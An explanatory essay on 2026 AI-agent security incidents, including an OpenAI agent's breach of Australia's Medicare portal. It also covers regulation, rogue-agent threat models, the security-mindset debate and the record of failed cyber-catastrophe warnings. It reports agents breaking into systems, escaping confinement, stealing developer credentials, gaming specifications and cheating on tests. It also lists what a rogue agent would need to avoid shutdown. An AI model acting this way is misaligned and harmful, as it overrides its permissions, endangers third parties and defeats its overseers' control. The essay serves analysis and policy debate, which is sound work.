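This matters because defenders use motive to decide what to protect. Suppose a health official ranks a department's systems by how much an attacker would want to get into them. Patient records, which criminals can sell, and the payment system come near the top. A portal of aggregate statistics comes last, and the official leaves it on old software for another year. The Medicare portal was in fact a legacy system, and the responsible minister asked for its data to move to a better-protected platform only after the breach. An agent's choice of target depends on its task, and almost any system might hold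 the answer to some question, so defenders can no longer count on attackers ignoring a dull website.

In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, issued a notice about a customer's AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. The agency calls this "specification gaming", in which an agent achieves the literal objective by a shortcut that conflicts with what the user wanted.

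The agency's annual threat report for 2026 treats such behaviour as a national concern. Yeni Şafak's *Australia warns of unprecedented AI threat to infrastructure* quotes the report as warning of new threats from the "unintended actions of AI agents and model testing". The report also covers hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea. Grouping these threats makes sense for defenders, who have to close the same flaws against all of them, but it is less helpful for predicting where the next intrusion will come. The report found that state hackers mainly want sensitive or non-public information, so officials can guess which systems those hackers will try. The agency also issued more than 4,400 warnings about potentially malicious activity in a year, up 80 per cent. That figure covers suspicious activity of every kind, so it can't be used to estimate how common stray agents are.

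The lack of hostility does limit the damage. An agent trying to obtain a statistic has no reason to wreck the server once it has the number, whereas a saboteur with the same access would go on to do damage. But the agent can still cause harm as a side effect. The gym's other customer lost a place in a class, and an agent that arranged hospital appointments in the same way could make a patient lose a place on an operating list.

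### Who did it, and who noticed

The assumption that the attacker is an outsider only partly holds. The agent was an outsider to Services Australia, so stronger perimeter defences would have helped there, but it was an insider to OpenAI, which had set its task and supplied its resources. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) describes two incidents on 19 July in which agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. In one, they escaped the computer meant to confine them and reached other systems. In the other, they stole company credentials and tampered with its cloud environment. A developer therefore has to guard against its agents much as it would against a dishonest employee, while everyone else faces them as outside attackers.

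Attribution worked in the Medicare case because OpenAI confessed. Governments rarely confess to spying on one another, and relying on companies to confess is risky too. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, the victim could tell that the attacker was an autonomous agent but didn't know whose it was until OpenAI came forward, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. One expert quoted there thinks some other companies may have been less forthcoming.

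A victim can learn from the company running an AI agent that the agent attacked it, but only if the company keeps records of what its agents do, reads them and tells the victim. Someone running a downloaded model may do none of these things.

Neither OpenAI nor the government noticed the intrusion when it happened. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, Ax Sharma of Manifold Security argued that if one of the best-resourced AI companies can't see its own agent probing someone else's system, other organisations should assume they can't either, unless they monitor their agents as they run.

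Once OpenAI looked, however, it could search past runs and report in some detail what the agent had read and written. Victims of foreign spies seldom get such detailed information. But Australia's first account of the breach came from the company responsible for it, so the government began its own forensic investigation with the Signals Directorate.

The government's early account also needs careful reading. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said in September that the agent's dealings with three other websites had been "entirely normal", but the tabled documents record a failed attempt to get non-public data from one of them, the Institute of Health and Welfare's site. Both statements could be true if the agent made an ordinary request and the site refused it. The difference matters because an agent that stops after a refusal is behaving as it should, and this one apparently stopped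 at one site but not at the next.

### The company behind the agent

Nobody ordered this attack, and the agent had nothing to lose. But OpenAI can lose customers and be sued, and it decides before each run how tightly to confine an agent and how closely to watch it. The threat of punishment can therefore still deter OpenAI from taking too few precautions.

It can also backfire, because a company that expects punishment for every incident it reports has a reason to keep quiet. Suppose the fine for an incident is F. If the company says nothing, there is a probability q that someone else finds out, in which case it pays F and an extra penalty G for concealment. A company that cared only about money would report the incident if

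F < q × (F + G)

With a hypothetical fine of $10 million and a 5 per cent chance of discovery, the extra penalty would have to exceed $190 million, or 19 times the fine. The chance of discovery may well be that low, because nobody in Canberra had noticed the Medicare breach after 83 days.

Companies currently decide for themselves whether to tell a victim. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged this to the Australian parliament in October and said they would welcome a law requiring them to report. The government plans to introduce one in 2027. But such a law will achieve little if companies can avoid reporting by never reviewing their agents' old runs. The proposed regulator could also penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models, which would make it harder to benefit from skipping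 those reviews.

Criminal law is a worse fit, because computer crimes usually require a guilty mind. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the law firm Sparke Helmore, explains that Australian prosecutors would have to prove that a person intended the unauthorised access or modification. This could be difficult if a model acted on its own or outside the limits its developer set. Prosecutors might also have to show that the agent reached "restricted data", which AustLII's *Computer-Based Crime* defines as data protected by an access control such as a password or encryption. The maximum sentence for unauthorised access to restricted data is two years.

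No court has considered whether these obstacles would have protected OpenAI. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the federal police had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, so the lack of charges is weak evidence that existing law cannot cover such a case. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told the Cyprus Mail that policymakers should consider enforcing existing laws against intrusion before writing new ones.

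The government accepted all 18 recommendations made by its review. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if an AI model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said nobody should be able to claim they didn't know the computer was dangerous.

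Such an offence would depend on how careful the company was rather than what it intended. Suppose one laboratory tests an agent on a closed copy of the internet, with staff watching, and the agent escapes through a flaw that nobody knew about. Another gives its agent access to the open internet, switches off the safeguards and reads the logs two months later. Neither laboratory wanted a break-in, but probably only the second would be guilty. A company would also find it harder now than in June to claim that a break-in surprised it, because it has read about everyone else's incidents. The Medicare breach might still not qualify as an offence, if a court decided that reading some file names and aggregate statistics was not harmful enough.

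In this case, attribution, deterrence and liability all depended on a company that people could find and that chose to cooperate. All three would work much less well against the same agent if nobody admitted to running it.

### An employee, a worm and a spy

People reach for familiar comparisons when they describe an agent like this, and each comparison suggests a different response.

| Attacker | Who set the task | Can change its method | Can be deterred by punishment | Stops if its sponsor stops it |
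|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who exceeds their authority | Employer | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Worm that escapes its author | Author | No, in most cases | No | No |
| Foreign spy | A government | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| The Medicare agent | OpenAI | Yes | No | Probably |

The employee is the closest match. Suppose a research firm asks a junior analyst for figures on medical spending. A ministry's website blocks access to some of them, so the analyst breaks in and puts them in the report. The firm wanted the figures but not the break-in. Its clients would ask how it had trained the analyst, who was supervising, and whether it rewarded people for results without asking how they got them. The same questions are worth asking about OpenAI.

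Comparing an AI attacker to a dishonest employee is misleading about scale. A dishonest analyst is one person, whereas a company may use the same model for thousands of tasks at once, so a bad tendency in the model can appear in any of them. The analyst also knows that breaking into a ministry can lead to prison, a threat that doesn't apply to a model. On the other hand, a developer can retrain or withdraw every copy of a model it controls, which no employer can do with its staff.

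A worm seems similar because its author may not intend what it ends up doing. The Morris worm of 1988 infected thousands of computers, about a tenth of those on the internet. An American appeals court upheld its author's conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991) because he had meant the program to enter other people's computers, whether or not he meant the damage. OpenAI's staff appear to have intended neither the entry nor the damage. Most worms also follow fixed instructions, so defenders can analyze one's code and learn what it will do next. The comparison would fit much better if an agent copied itself out of its developer's control and kept running.

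To the victim, the breach looked most like espionage. The intruder read files quietly and broke nothing, and Albanese raised it with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, much as he might have complained to an ambassador. Unlike a spy, however, the agent was not seeking secrets or trying to keep its access. Officials who mistook it for a spy would look for a strategy behind its choice of target and find none. They might also blame a government. If the agent had belonged to a Chinese company, many people in Canberra would have struggled to believe the breach was an accident.

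### Tools and threat actors

The Medicare agent was working for OpenAI, although it did the work badly, and it did not keep its access to the portal after it finished. Researchers who study highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (HACCAs) worry about systems that would keep operating on their own. A HACCA could plan and carry out attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without supervision. It would be at least as capable as an OC3 team on RAND's scale, which is equivalent to about ten experienced hackers.

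In 2026 these researchers distinguished between an AI system used as a tool and one that is itself a threat actor. As a tool, the system works for a state or a gang and does work that would otherwise take a much larger team of hackers. The state or gang is still the attacker in the threat model, with its own motives, budget and fear of retaliation. The system becomes a threat actor if its operators permanently lose the ability to direct it, change it or shut it down. After that, knowing what the operators want is little help in predicting what the system will attack.

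Operators might lose control because the system pursues something they did not intend. For example, an agent sent against a foreign military network might spread to civilian systems and shut down hospitals. Several agents working in overlapping networks might also interact and cause outages that none would have caused alone. Or an adversary might seize an agent's command channel and turn it on its owners. A captured agent that obeys its captor is still a tool, though, so the ordinary threat model applies, with the adversary as the operator.

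To survive alone, a rogue system would have to do five things that its operators could otherwise help with:

- keep itself running on computers it can use
- coordinate its copies
- obtain computing power and money
- avoid detection and shutdown
- adapt as defences improve

If defenders delete an agent that works for a state, its operators can restart it. A rogue agent has no operators to do this, and it must keep to its own objectives while its former operators and its victims try to tamper with it or switch it off. The researchers therefore think early HACCAs are unlikely to sustain themselves. Guan and colleagues' experimental worm could already copy itself, but it ran only on a test network and could not hide.

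The researchers also warn that the change to self-sustaining systems may be hard to anticipate, and some simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose 100 copies of a rogue agent are running and defenders remove a tenth of them each week. A share r of the surviving copies then manage to make one new copy each. After t weeks, the expected number of copies is

100 × (0.9 × (1 + r))^t

If r is 5 per cent, about 23 copies remain after 26 weeks, and the number is falling. If r is 15 per cent, there are about 245, and the number is growing. A modest improvement in the agent is therefore enough to turn a temporary nuisance into a lasting one. In practice the agent would have to improve by more than this, because a method that finds one copy will often find many.

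Using measurements available in early 2026, the researchers roughly estimated when AI systems would have a 50% chance of completing a month of skilled work. Extending existing trends gave late 2028 for software engineering and the second quarter of 2030 for hacking. They call this a sketch, and it could be wrong in either direction. An agent that has to avoid detection needs much better than a 50% chance of success at each critical step, which would push the date back. But the estimate used models that came before Mythos, so progress in hacking may already be ahead of it.

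By these standards, the Medicare agent was a poorly supervised tool. It did something its developer had not intended, but losing control also means being unable to stop the system. Nothing in the public record suggests that OpenAI could not have stopped the agent if anyone had been watching.

### The security mindset

An older dispute is about whether developers should think of an AI system as an opponent at all. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier describes the "security mindset" as thinking about how things can be made to fail, whereas engineers normally think about how to make them work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that people who build powerful AI need this mindset too.

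MIRI's dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) distinguishes the security mindset from simply imagining attacks and blocking them. A programmer who worries that someone will steal a file of passwords might encrypt it, but the computer then has to store the key, which an attacker may also steal. Someone with the security mindset asks whether the computer needs to be able to reconstruct the passwords at all. The aim is to defend against mistakes in one's own assumptions, so the approach applies even without a human enemy.

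*AI safety mindset*, an essay first published on the website Arbital, gives the argument a more mathematical form. An engineer building a bridge needs to find one design that stands up. Someone designing a secure system has a harder task:

- Bridge: there is a design d that works.
- Secure system: there is a design d such that, for every attack a within the opponent's reach, d survives a.

A powerful optimiser (a system that searches very effectively for ways to achieve its goal) creates the harder kind of problem even if nobody intends harm. A developer who expects it to choose the intended action assumes that every other available action scores worse. The essay's main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that maximises a reward signal. Hutter imagined that programmers would control the signal and use it to train the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that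 AIXI could get more reward by taking control of the signal from them. This behaviour would follow from AIXI's definition rather than from a malfunction.

More searching makes such surprises more likely. Suppose each option that the developer did not consider has an independent one in 10,000 chance of scoring higher than the intended action. A system that examines 100 of these options has about a 1 per cent chance of finding a loophole, and one that examines 100,000 is almost certain to find one.

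The essay also describes a limit of the comparison with computer security. A bank's security team will face adversaries no matter what it does, but an AI system will not be an adversary if its developers succeed.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks this difference undermines the comparison. He argues that security is hard because intelligent opponents look for flaws and exploit them, and training a model involves no such opponent. If a computer defence blocks 99 per cent of new attacks, attackers switch to the other 1 per cent and soon it blocks almost nothing. But a training method that produces an AI with acceptable values 99 per cent of the time will go on doing so, because the training algorithm doesn't change to defeat it.

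Pope accepts that users will try to make a finished model misbehave, and that a badly misaligned AI would be a real adversary. But he argues that a possible future adversary can't sabotage the research meant to prevent it. He also doubts that instincts from security suit machine learning, and notes that the security mindset would be a terrible way to raise a child. Researchers can usually swap neighbouring layers of a neural network or double its size without breaking it, whereas similar changes to an encryption scheme would probably ruin it.

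People who defend the comparison mostly agree that the training process isn't itself hostile, but argue that training searches for a system that scores well and may find a hostile one. Developers therefore need to examine what they are rewarding before training begins. The main disagreement is about how often an ordinary choice of goals and data would produce a hostile system. Yudkowsky's side thinks this would happen easily, because only a small share of possible values would be acceptable. Pope thinks large models already learn much of what people mean from their training data. Others who share his optimism expect AI systems to learn human caution as well, and think that a system roughly willing to accept correction would let its developers fix its remaining faults.

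### What the incidents add to the dispute

The Medicare breach supports Yudkowsky on a point that many people once found far-fetched. An agent given a routine research question found an option that its developer had overlooked, and this led to a break-in. No hostile person was involved, and there is no evidence that the AI was hostile.

OpenAI's report on the July incidents has similar implications. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI found that agents behaved worst when they had plenty of time and computing power to spend on a task that might be impossible. As the essay on AIXI implies, more searching should turn up more loopholes. A simpler explanation is that when a task has no honest solution, agents can succeed only by cheating.

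Some of the cheating had nothing to do with computer security. Jeffrey Ladish, whose organisation Palisade Research studies the motivations of AI agents, told Insurance Journal that cheating on other kinds of test suggested a deeper problem, just as a pupil who cheats in every class is more worrying than one who cheats only in computing. If he is right, training agents not to tamper with websites will not solve the problem.

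These events also offer some support for Pope's side. The Medicare agent kept no access to the portal, though a hostile system might have wanted it, and it was apparently still pursuing the task its developer had set. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested several models under deliberately permissive conditions and found that agents took unsanctioned action involving real people or organisations in ten of 122 runs (8 per cent). Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 such actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. Unless the institute tested Mythos 5 far more often, the gap suggests that misbehaviour depends heavily on how developers build and train a model, and that they can therefore reduce it.

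The attacks on OpenAI's own systems are harder for Pope's side to explain away. Whatever their goals, the agents stole their developer's credentials and got past its barriers. A developer has to contain such an agent as it would an intruder, even if the agent doesn't want to be one. This is compatible with Pope's view of training, but it means that the adversary he treated as a future problem can appear, in a limited form, before anyone has built a system with hostile goals of its own.

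The incidents also make his 99 per cent less comforting. He was writing about how often a training method produces a good system. A system that is good by this standard may still misbehave in a tiny share of its runs, and companies run these systems an enormous number of times. If one run in ten million ended in a break-in, a billion runs would produce 100 break-ins.

Training and use are also harder to separate than they were. CNA describes the Medicare breach as happening during training, while OpenAI called it an internal evaluation, and the company's review covered both kinds of run. Developers now let agents act on real computers before the agents are finished. Suppose an agent in training breaks into a website, finds the right answer and earns a reward because nobody checked how it got there. It will then be more likely to break into the next one. This can happen without an adversary,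 and it follows from Pope's observation that a learner tends to repeat what earned it a reward. To prevent it, the developer has to ask in advance how an agent could earn the reward without doing the work, which is the habit Yudkowsky recommended.

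## What failed warnings of cyber catastrophe show about warnings of AI catastrophe

For more than 35 years, people have imagined how computers could bring down a country, and nothing on that scale has happened. Many sceptics think the warnings about AI repeat the mistake. Whether they are right depends on what the earlier warnings predicted and why it did not happen.

### From keyboards to Pearl Harbor

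In December 1990 a panel of the US National Research Council released *Computers at Risk* (dated 1991). The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Fears ‘Major Computer Disaster’* quoted its best-known line, a warning that future terrorists "may be able to do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb". The panel thought the country had so far escaped disaster by luck, because nobody had been both able and willing to attack its critical computers, and it expected that luck to end soon.

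"May be able to" is a claim about ability, so a lack of attacks cannot refute it. "Soon" is vague, but a reader in 2000 could fairly have called it wrong. The panel also predicted that disruptions would increase unless people designed and used computers more responsibly, and they did increase, as the two worms of 2017 showed.

Winn Schwartau, a security writer, coined the phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor" in testimony to Congress in 1991, the same year he published a novel about a computer attack on the United States. Schwartau (1994) stressed in *Information Warfare* how heavily the American economy depended on more than 125 million connected computers. The phrase suggests a surprise attack with many deaths, like the Japanese attack of 1941, which killed about 2,400 Americans. But it does not specify an attacker, an amount of damage or a date, so the warning could not be proved wrong by any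 number of years without such an attack.

Later scenarios were more specific about method. Government Executive (1997) described how an attacker might black out Detroit by guessing the electric company's password and ordering its computer to cut the power. Hackers did something similar in Ukraine 18 years later, and engineers restored power within six hours. The scenario was roughly right about the break-in but gave no reason to expect a lasting disaster.

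Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, came closest to defining the event. In *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (Panetta, 2012), he told business executives in New York that attackers could derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate cities' water or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. Several such attacks at once, combined with a physical attack, could be a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that caused destruction and deaths and paralysed the nation. He had some evidence for this, as a virus had just ruined more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company and intruders had got into the control systems of American infrastructure.

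That definition is clear enough for people to recognise the event if it happens, but Panetta said only that it "could" happen and gave no date. The year before, he had told senators that the next Pearl Harbor "could very well be" a cyberattack (quoted in Trautman, 2016, *Is Cyberattack the Next Pearl Harbor?*). He came closest to giving a deadline when he called 2012 "a pre-9/11 moment". If he meant that an attack would come within a few years, he was wrong.

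These warnings were typical. *Cyber Pearl Harbor* (Lawson and Middleton, 2019) traced the analogy through 25 years of American debate and found that its meaning hardly changed. Government officials did most to spread it, often without evidence or a clear idea of who would attack, and journalists repeated their claims uncritically.

### The argument from failed predictions

The sceptics' argument runs as follows:

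1. For decades, experts predicted a catastrophe caused by computer attacks.
2. The catastrophe did not come.
3. Warnings of AI catastrophe resemble those warnings.
4. So warnings of AI catastrophe deserve little credence.

Political scientists blame the failed cyber warnings on "threat inflation", an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, Brito and Watkins (2011) compared the cyber warnings with the American case for invading Iraq in 2003. Officials had grouped chemical and biological weapons with nuclear ones, which let them attach the horror of a nuclear explosion to weapons that were more likely but far less destructive. Brito and Watkins thought the cyber warnings did something similar. A prominent commission had presented hundreds of thousands of daily probes of Pentagon computers as evidence of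 a national crisis, although a probe is much less serious than a break-in, let alone a disaster.

They accepted that the risks from criminals and hostile states were real. They complained that the public could not check the evidence for anything worse, while a growing industry profited from the alarm. *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply on Princeton CITP's blog, rejected their conclusions but agreed that the subject deserved debate.

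One widely repeated number shows how inflation can happen without anyone lying. In 1998 George Smith examined the claim that hackers had broken into Pentagon computers 250,000 times in 1995, in Issues in Science and Technology's *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?* The Pentagon had received about 500 reports. It assumed that people reported only 0.2 per cent of intrusions, and divided:

500 / 0.002 = 250,000

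If people had reported 2 per cent, the estimate would have been 25,000. The scientist who led the investigation of a well-known Air Force break-in called the original estimate bogus because it included harmless probes and mistakes by legitimate users. Smith also noted that a main author of a 1997 Pentagon advisory report urging an immediate $580 million investment in security research was an executive at a company that sold computer security.

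More recent critics add that exaggeration does harm. *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024), from the British foreign-affairs institute Chatham House, points out that none of the predicted systemic collapses has occurred. It argues that talk of doom draws attention away from ransomware and espionage, and makes Russia's hackers seem more powerful than they are. Others think the fixation on physical destruction distracted the United States from threats like the hacking Russia used to interfere in the 2016 presidential election.

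Tom Johansmeyer, who compiled the worm data that Halstead and Righetti used, applies the argument directly to AI in *AI and Cyber* (2025), a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI. He thinks fear of AI in cybersecurity is outpacing the evidence, as fear of cyberwar did. One sign he points to is the number of sentences about what AI "could" or "may" do. He argues that people who have evidence have less need of such words.

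Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They expect people to stay in control and defences to adapt as AI spreads, and they favour policies that make society resilient over policies built around a speculative catastrophe. Their argument doesn't depend on the cyber warnings having failed, so it could be right even if the argument from failed predictions is wrong.

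The first premise of that argument is only partly true. The loudest warnings came from officials, and specialists disagreed with them from early on. Smith was sceptical in 1998, the 1999 Monterey study explained why most groups would hesitate, and Denning doubted in 2000 that terrorists were about to attack by computer. This record gives more reason to distrust officials with budgets to defend than to distrust experts in general. AI companies also have something to sell, so it is reasonable to treat their claims about how powerful their models are with the same suspicion.

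The third premise is true of the rhetoric, but people use "could" for anything that has not happened yet, whether or not it will. A geologist would say that a major earthquake could hit a city that has had none in living memory, and the right response would be to ask about the fault underneath.

The evidence behind the two sets of warnings also differs. The Pentagon refused to release proof that the hackers in its 1997 exercise could have taken down the power grid. Outsiders can test many AI models themselves, and government institutes publish some of their results. Claims about what AI can do are therefore much easier to check than the Pentagon's were, but these tests do little to show whether those abilities would lead to a catastrophe.

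### What 35 quiet years rule out

Suppose the chance of a cyber catastrophe has been the same every year since 1991. If that chance is p, the probability of 35 years without one is (1 − p)^35. This falls to 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/35) ≈ 8.2%

At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the record rules out only an annual chance of catastrophe above about 8 per cent, and a much lower chance would still be alarming.

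| Chance each year | Chance of 35 years with no catastrophe | Chance of at least one in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 10% |
| 2% | 49% | 18% |
| 5% | 17% | 40% |
| 8% | 5% | 57% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 65% |

Thirty-five years without a cyber catastrophe are strong evidence against predictions that one was imminent, but they hardly help in choosing between lower estimates of the risk. Someone who in 1991 considered yearly chances of 10 per cent and 1 per cent equally plausible should now give the higher figure a probability of only about 3 per cent. If the two figures had been 2 per cent and 1 per cent, the higher one should still get about 41 per cent. Yet a yearly chance of 2 per cent implies nearly twice as much danger over the next decade as a chance of 1 per cent.

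The chance has not been constant. Fewer vital services depended on networks in 1991, so the early years are weaker evidence about the chance today. Taken alone, the 14 years since Panetta's speech rule out only chances above 19 per cent a year.

AI shortens the relevant record much further, because AI agents have been able to do most of the work of a break-in for only perhaps two years. Two years without a catastrophe rule out only an annual chance above 78 per cent, and almost nobody believes the chance is that high. The longer record still matters where AI leaves the old obstacles in place, such as the difficulty of turning a break-in into a lasting blackout. There is hardly any record to extrapolate from for an AI system that pursues its own goals.

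### Warnings that change the outcome

A warning can also fail to come true because people acted on it. American officials and legislators did react to warnings of cyber catastrophe. In *Cyber Threat or Cyber Threat Inflation?*, Mok (2017) counts more than 90 cybersecurity bills in Congress in two years and five executive orders from President Obama, who also proposed raising the cyber defence budget by 35 per cent to $19 billion.

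Spending money on a problem doesn't prove that the money solved it. Panetta said the country would stay vulnerable unless Congress passed the Cybersecurity Act of 2012. The Senate blocked the bill the following month, and the cyber Pearl Harbor he warned of still didn't happen. Ciaran Martin's explanation is that people kept manual backups and that capable attackers were few and calculating, which also had little to do with anyone's warnings.

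Defenders seem to have learned more from real attacks than from imagined ones. Email filters and regular updates spread after worms had infected millions of machines. In 1994 two young British hackers broke into an Air Force laboratory in New York State. The break-in did little damage and left the Air Force with better defences. The scientists sent to stop the hackers had to write new software to detect intruders, and according to Issues in Science and Technology, they later turned it into a commercial product.

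The argument from failed predictions also leaves out forecasts that were too cautious. AI acquired the skills covered in the biology and worm surveys sooner than the experts expected, although those in the worm survey probably overestimated the harm that would follow.

The cyber warnings show a similar pattern. The 1990 panel was right that computers had many security flaws and that more people would learn to exploit them, and Panetta was right about intruders in control systems. The warnings were weak where they inferred catastrophe from intrusion. This history gives sceptics an argument of some force against AI warnings that depend on the same step, but not against claims that AI will soon be able to do something new.

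### Yampolskiy's single chance

Learning from attacks requires surviving them. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, might not allow this. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, set out the argument (the second author appears to be a joke about Microsoft's spelling checker). It has four steps:

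1. Every security system eventually fails.
2. When an ordinary system fails, the damage is usually tolerable and its owners get another chance.
3. A single failure to control a superintelligent system could kill everyone.
4. So the number of failures must be zero, which no security system can achieve.

Yampolskiy treats the AI of 2016 as an ordinary security problem, but he thinks general AI, which can work in any field, is different. Software companies release unfinished versions to find their faults, but doing so with general AI would be no use if the first serious fault were fatal. He also treats control as all or nothing, whereas a thief who breaks into a company may get only some of its data.

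If the third step is right, the cyber record is not reassuring, because decades of recovering from survivable failures are no evidence about a kind of failure from which nobody recovers.

The first step of Yampolskiy's argument is weaker than it looks, because even if everything fails sometimes, it doesn't follow that any particular failure will be total. He supports the step with examples of picked locks and prison escapes, but one escape doesn't empty a prison, and most prisons keep most of their inmates.

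The main reply comes from his own list of AI failures from 1959 to 2016, which includes a Soviet warning system that falsely reported a nuclear attack, a factory robot that killed a man and a fatal self-driving car crash. He predicts that such failures will become more frequent and more serious as AI improves. If so, people should see bad failures before the worst one. Some respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts and other forecasters, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), expected warning events to bring protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

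How much comfort this gives depends on two numbers. Suppose people need k failures to learn how to control a technology, and each failure independently has a chance u of being one from which nobody recovers. The chance of surviving the lessons is

(1 − u)^k

If engineers need to learn from 20 failures and 1 per cent of failures are unrecoverable, the chance of getting through all 20 without an unrecoverable one is 82 per cent. If 10 per cent are unrecoverable, the chance is 12 per cent. In computer security, so few failures have been unrecoverable that engineers could learn from thousands of them. Yampolskiy in effect claims that nearly all failures of a superintelligence would be unrecoverable. The reply is that people can do most of the learning earlier, on weaker systems, while few failures are unrecoverable.

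Early failures help developers prevent later ones only if stronger systems fail for the same reasons as weaker ones. If an agent breaks into a website because nobody checked how it earned its reward, developers learn something useful about any system trained that way. But a system clever enough to behave well until it could no longer be stopped would produce no such early failures, and its good behaviour would look like success. A sudden jump in ability would also leave little time to apply the lessons. The argument for learning from early failures is strongest if AI improves in small steps and developers investigate each failure before taking the next step.

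### Warning signs that people can use

Even a clear failure doesn't guarantee a response. Peter Neumann, a computer-security expert, told a U.S. Senate hearing in 1998 that it might take "a Chernobyl-scale event" to make people sufficiently aware of the danger to infrastructure. If people also need a disaster on that scale to recognize the danger from AI, their chance to respond depends on the first disaster being no worse than Chernobyl.

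A useful warning sign has to be much more common when the danger is real than when it isn't. The daily probes of Pentagon computers failed this test because curious people and criminals probe computers all the time. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and a sign appears 90 per cent of the time before disasters but 80 per cent of the time anyway. Seeing it should raise the estimate only to 11 per cent. A sign that appears before 60 per cent of disasters and 5 per cent of the time otherwise should raise it to 57 per cent, even though it misses more disasters.

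Someone also has to notice the sign, and OpenAI took almost two months to notice the Medicare breach. People must also agree beforehand on what counts and what they will do about it, or they will argue about whether it has happened. Respondents to the forecasting survey, for example, were asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count, because the question covered only initial releases and the models were already out. An argument about whether an "electronic Pearl Harbor" had happened would have been much harder to settle.

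One possible sign of lost control is an AI agent that keeps running for a month on computers its developer doesn't control, despite efforts to remove it. This would be hard to dismiss, but it might come too late. An agent that did the same on a closed test network would provide an earlier sign, and companies could agree in advance to withhold any model that managed it. But earlier signs are easier to dismiss. A developer could object, perhaps correctly, that the test network was easier to survive on than the real internet.

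### The forecasts of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its survey between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Unlike Panetta, it asked for probabilities, thresholds and dates. It defined a global catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, which today would mean over 800 million people. These are the median expert's estimates of the chance that AI causes one:

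| Progress in AI up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The risk estimates for rapid and slow AI progress differ about twelvefold for 2030 and fivefold for later dates. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether a disaster would be severe enough to kill a tenth of humanity. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 per cent, and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30 per cent.

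The argument from failed predictions doesn't rule out estimates this low. A 10 per cent chance by 2100 averages about 0.14 per cent a year, and at that rate there is a 95 per cent chance of going 35 years without a catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe therefore can't refute such a forecast now or for a long time to come, so readers have to judge it by the reasons behind it and by how well the same people forecast smaller events.

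Respondents thought a smaller disaster far more likely. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent, and the median member of the public 35 per cent. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

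Both experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens by 2050, has an even chance of happening by 2035. For the experts, this implies a chance of roughly 31 per cent by 2035. If no such event happens by then, that would be only weak evidence against the experts, because their forecast implies about a two-in-three chance of that outcome.

The experts' forecasts of losses from computer-enabled crime will be easier to check. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in such losses to the FBI in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. The median forecast for 2026 was $25 billion if AI progress through 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI's next annual count will be an early test of whether these forecasters also expect too much damage.
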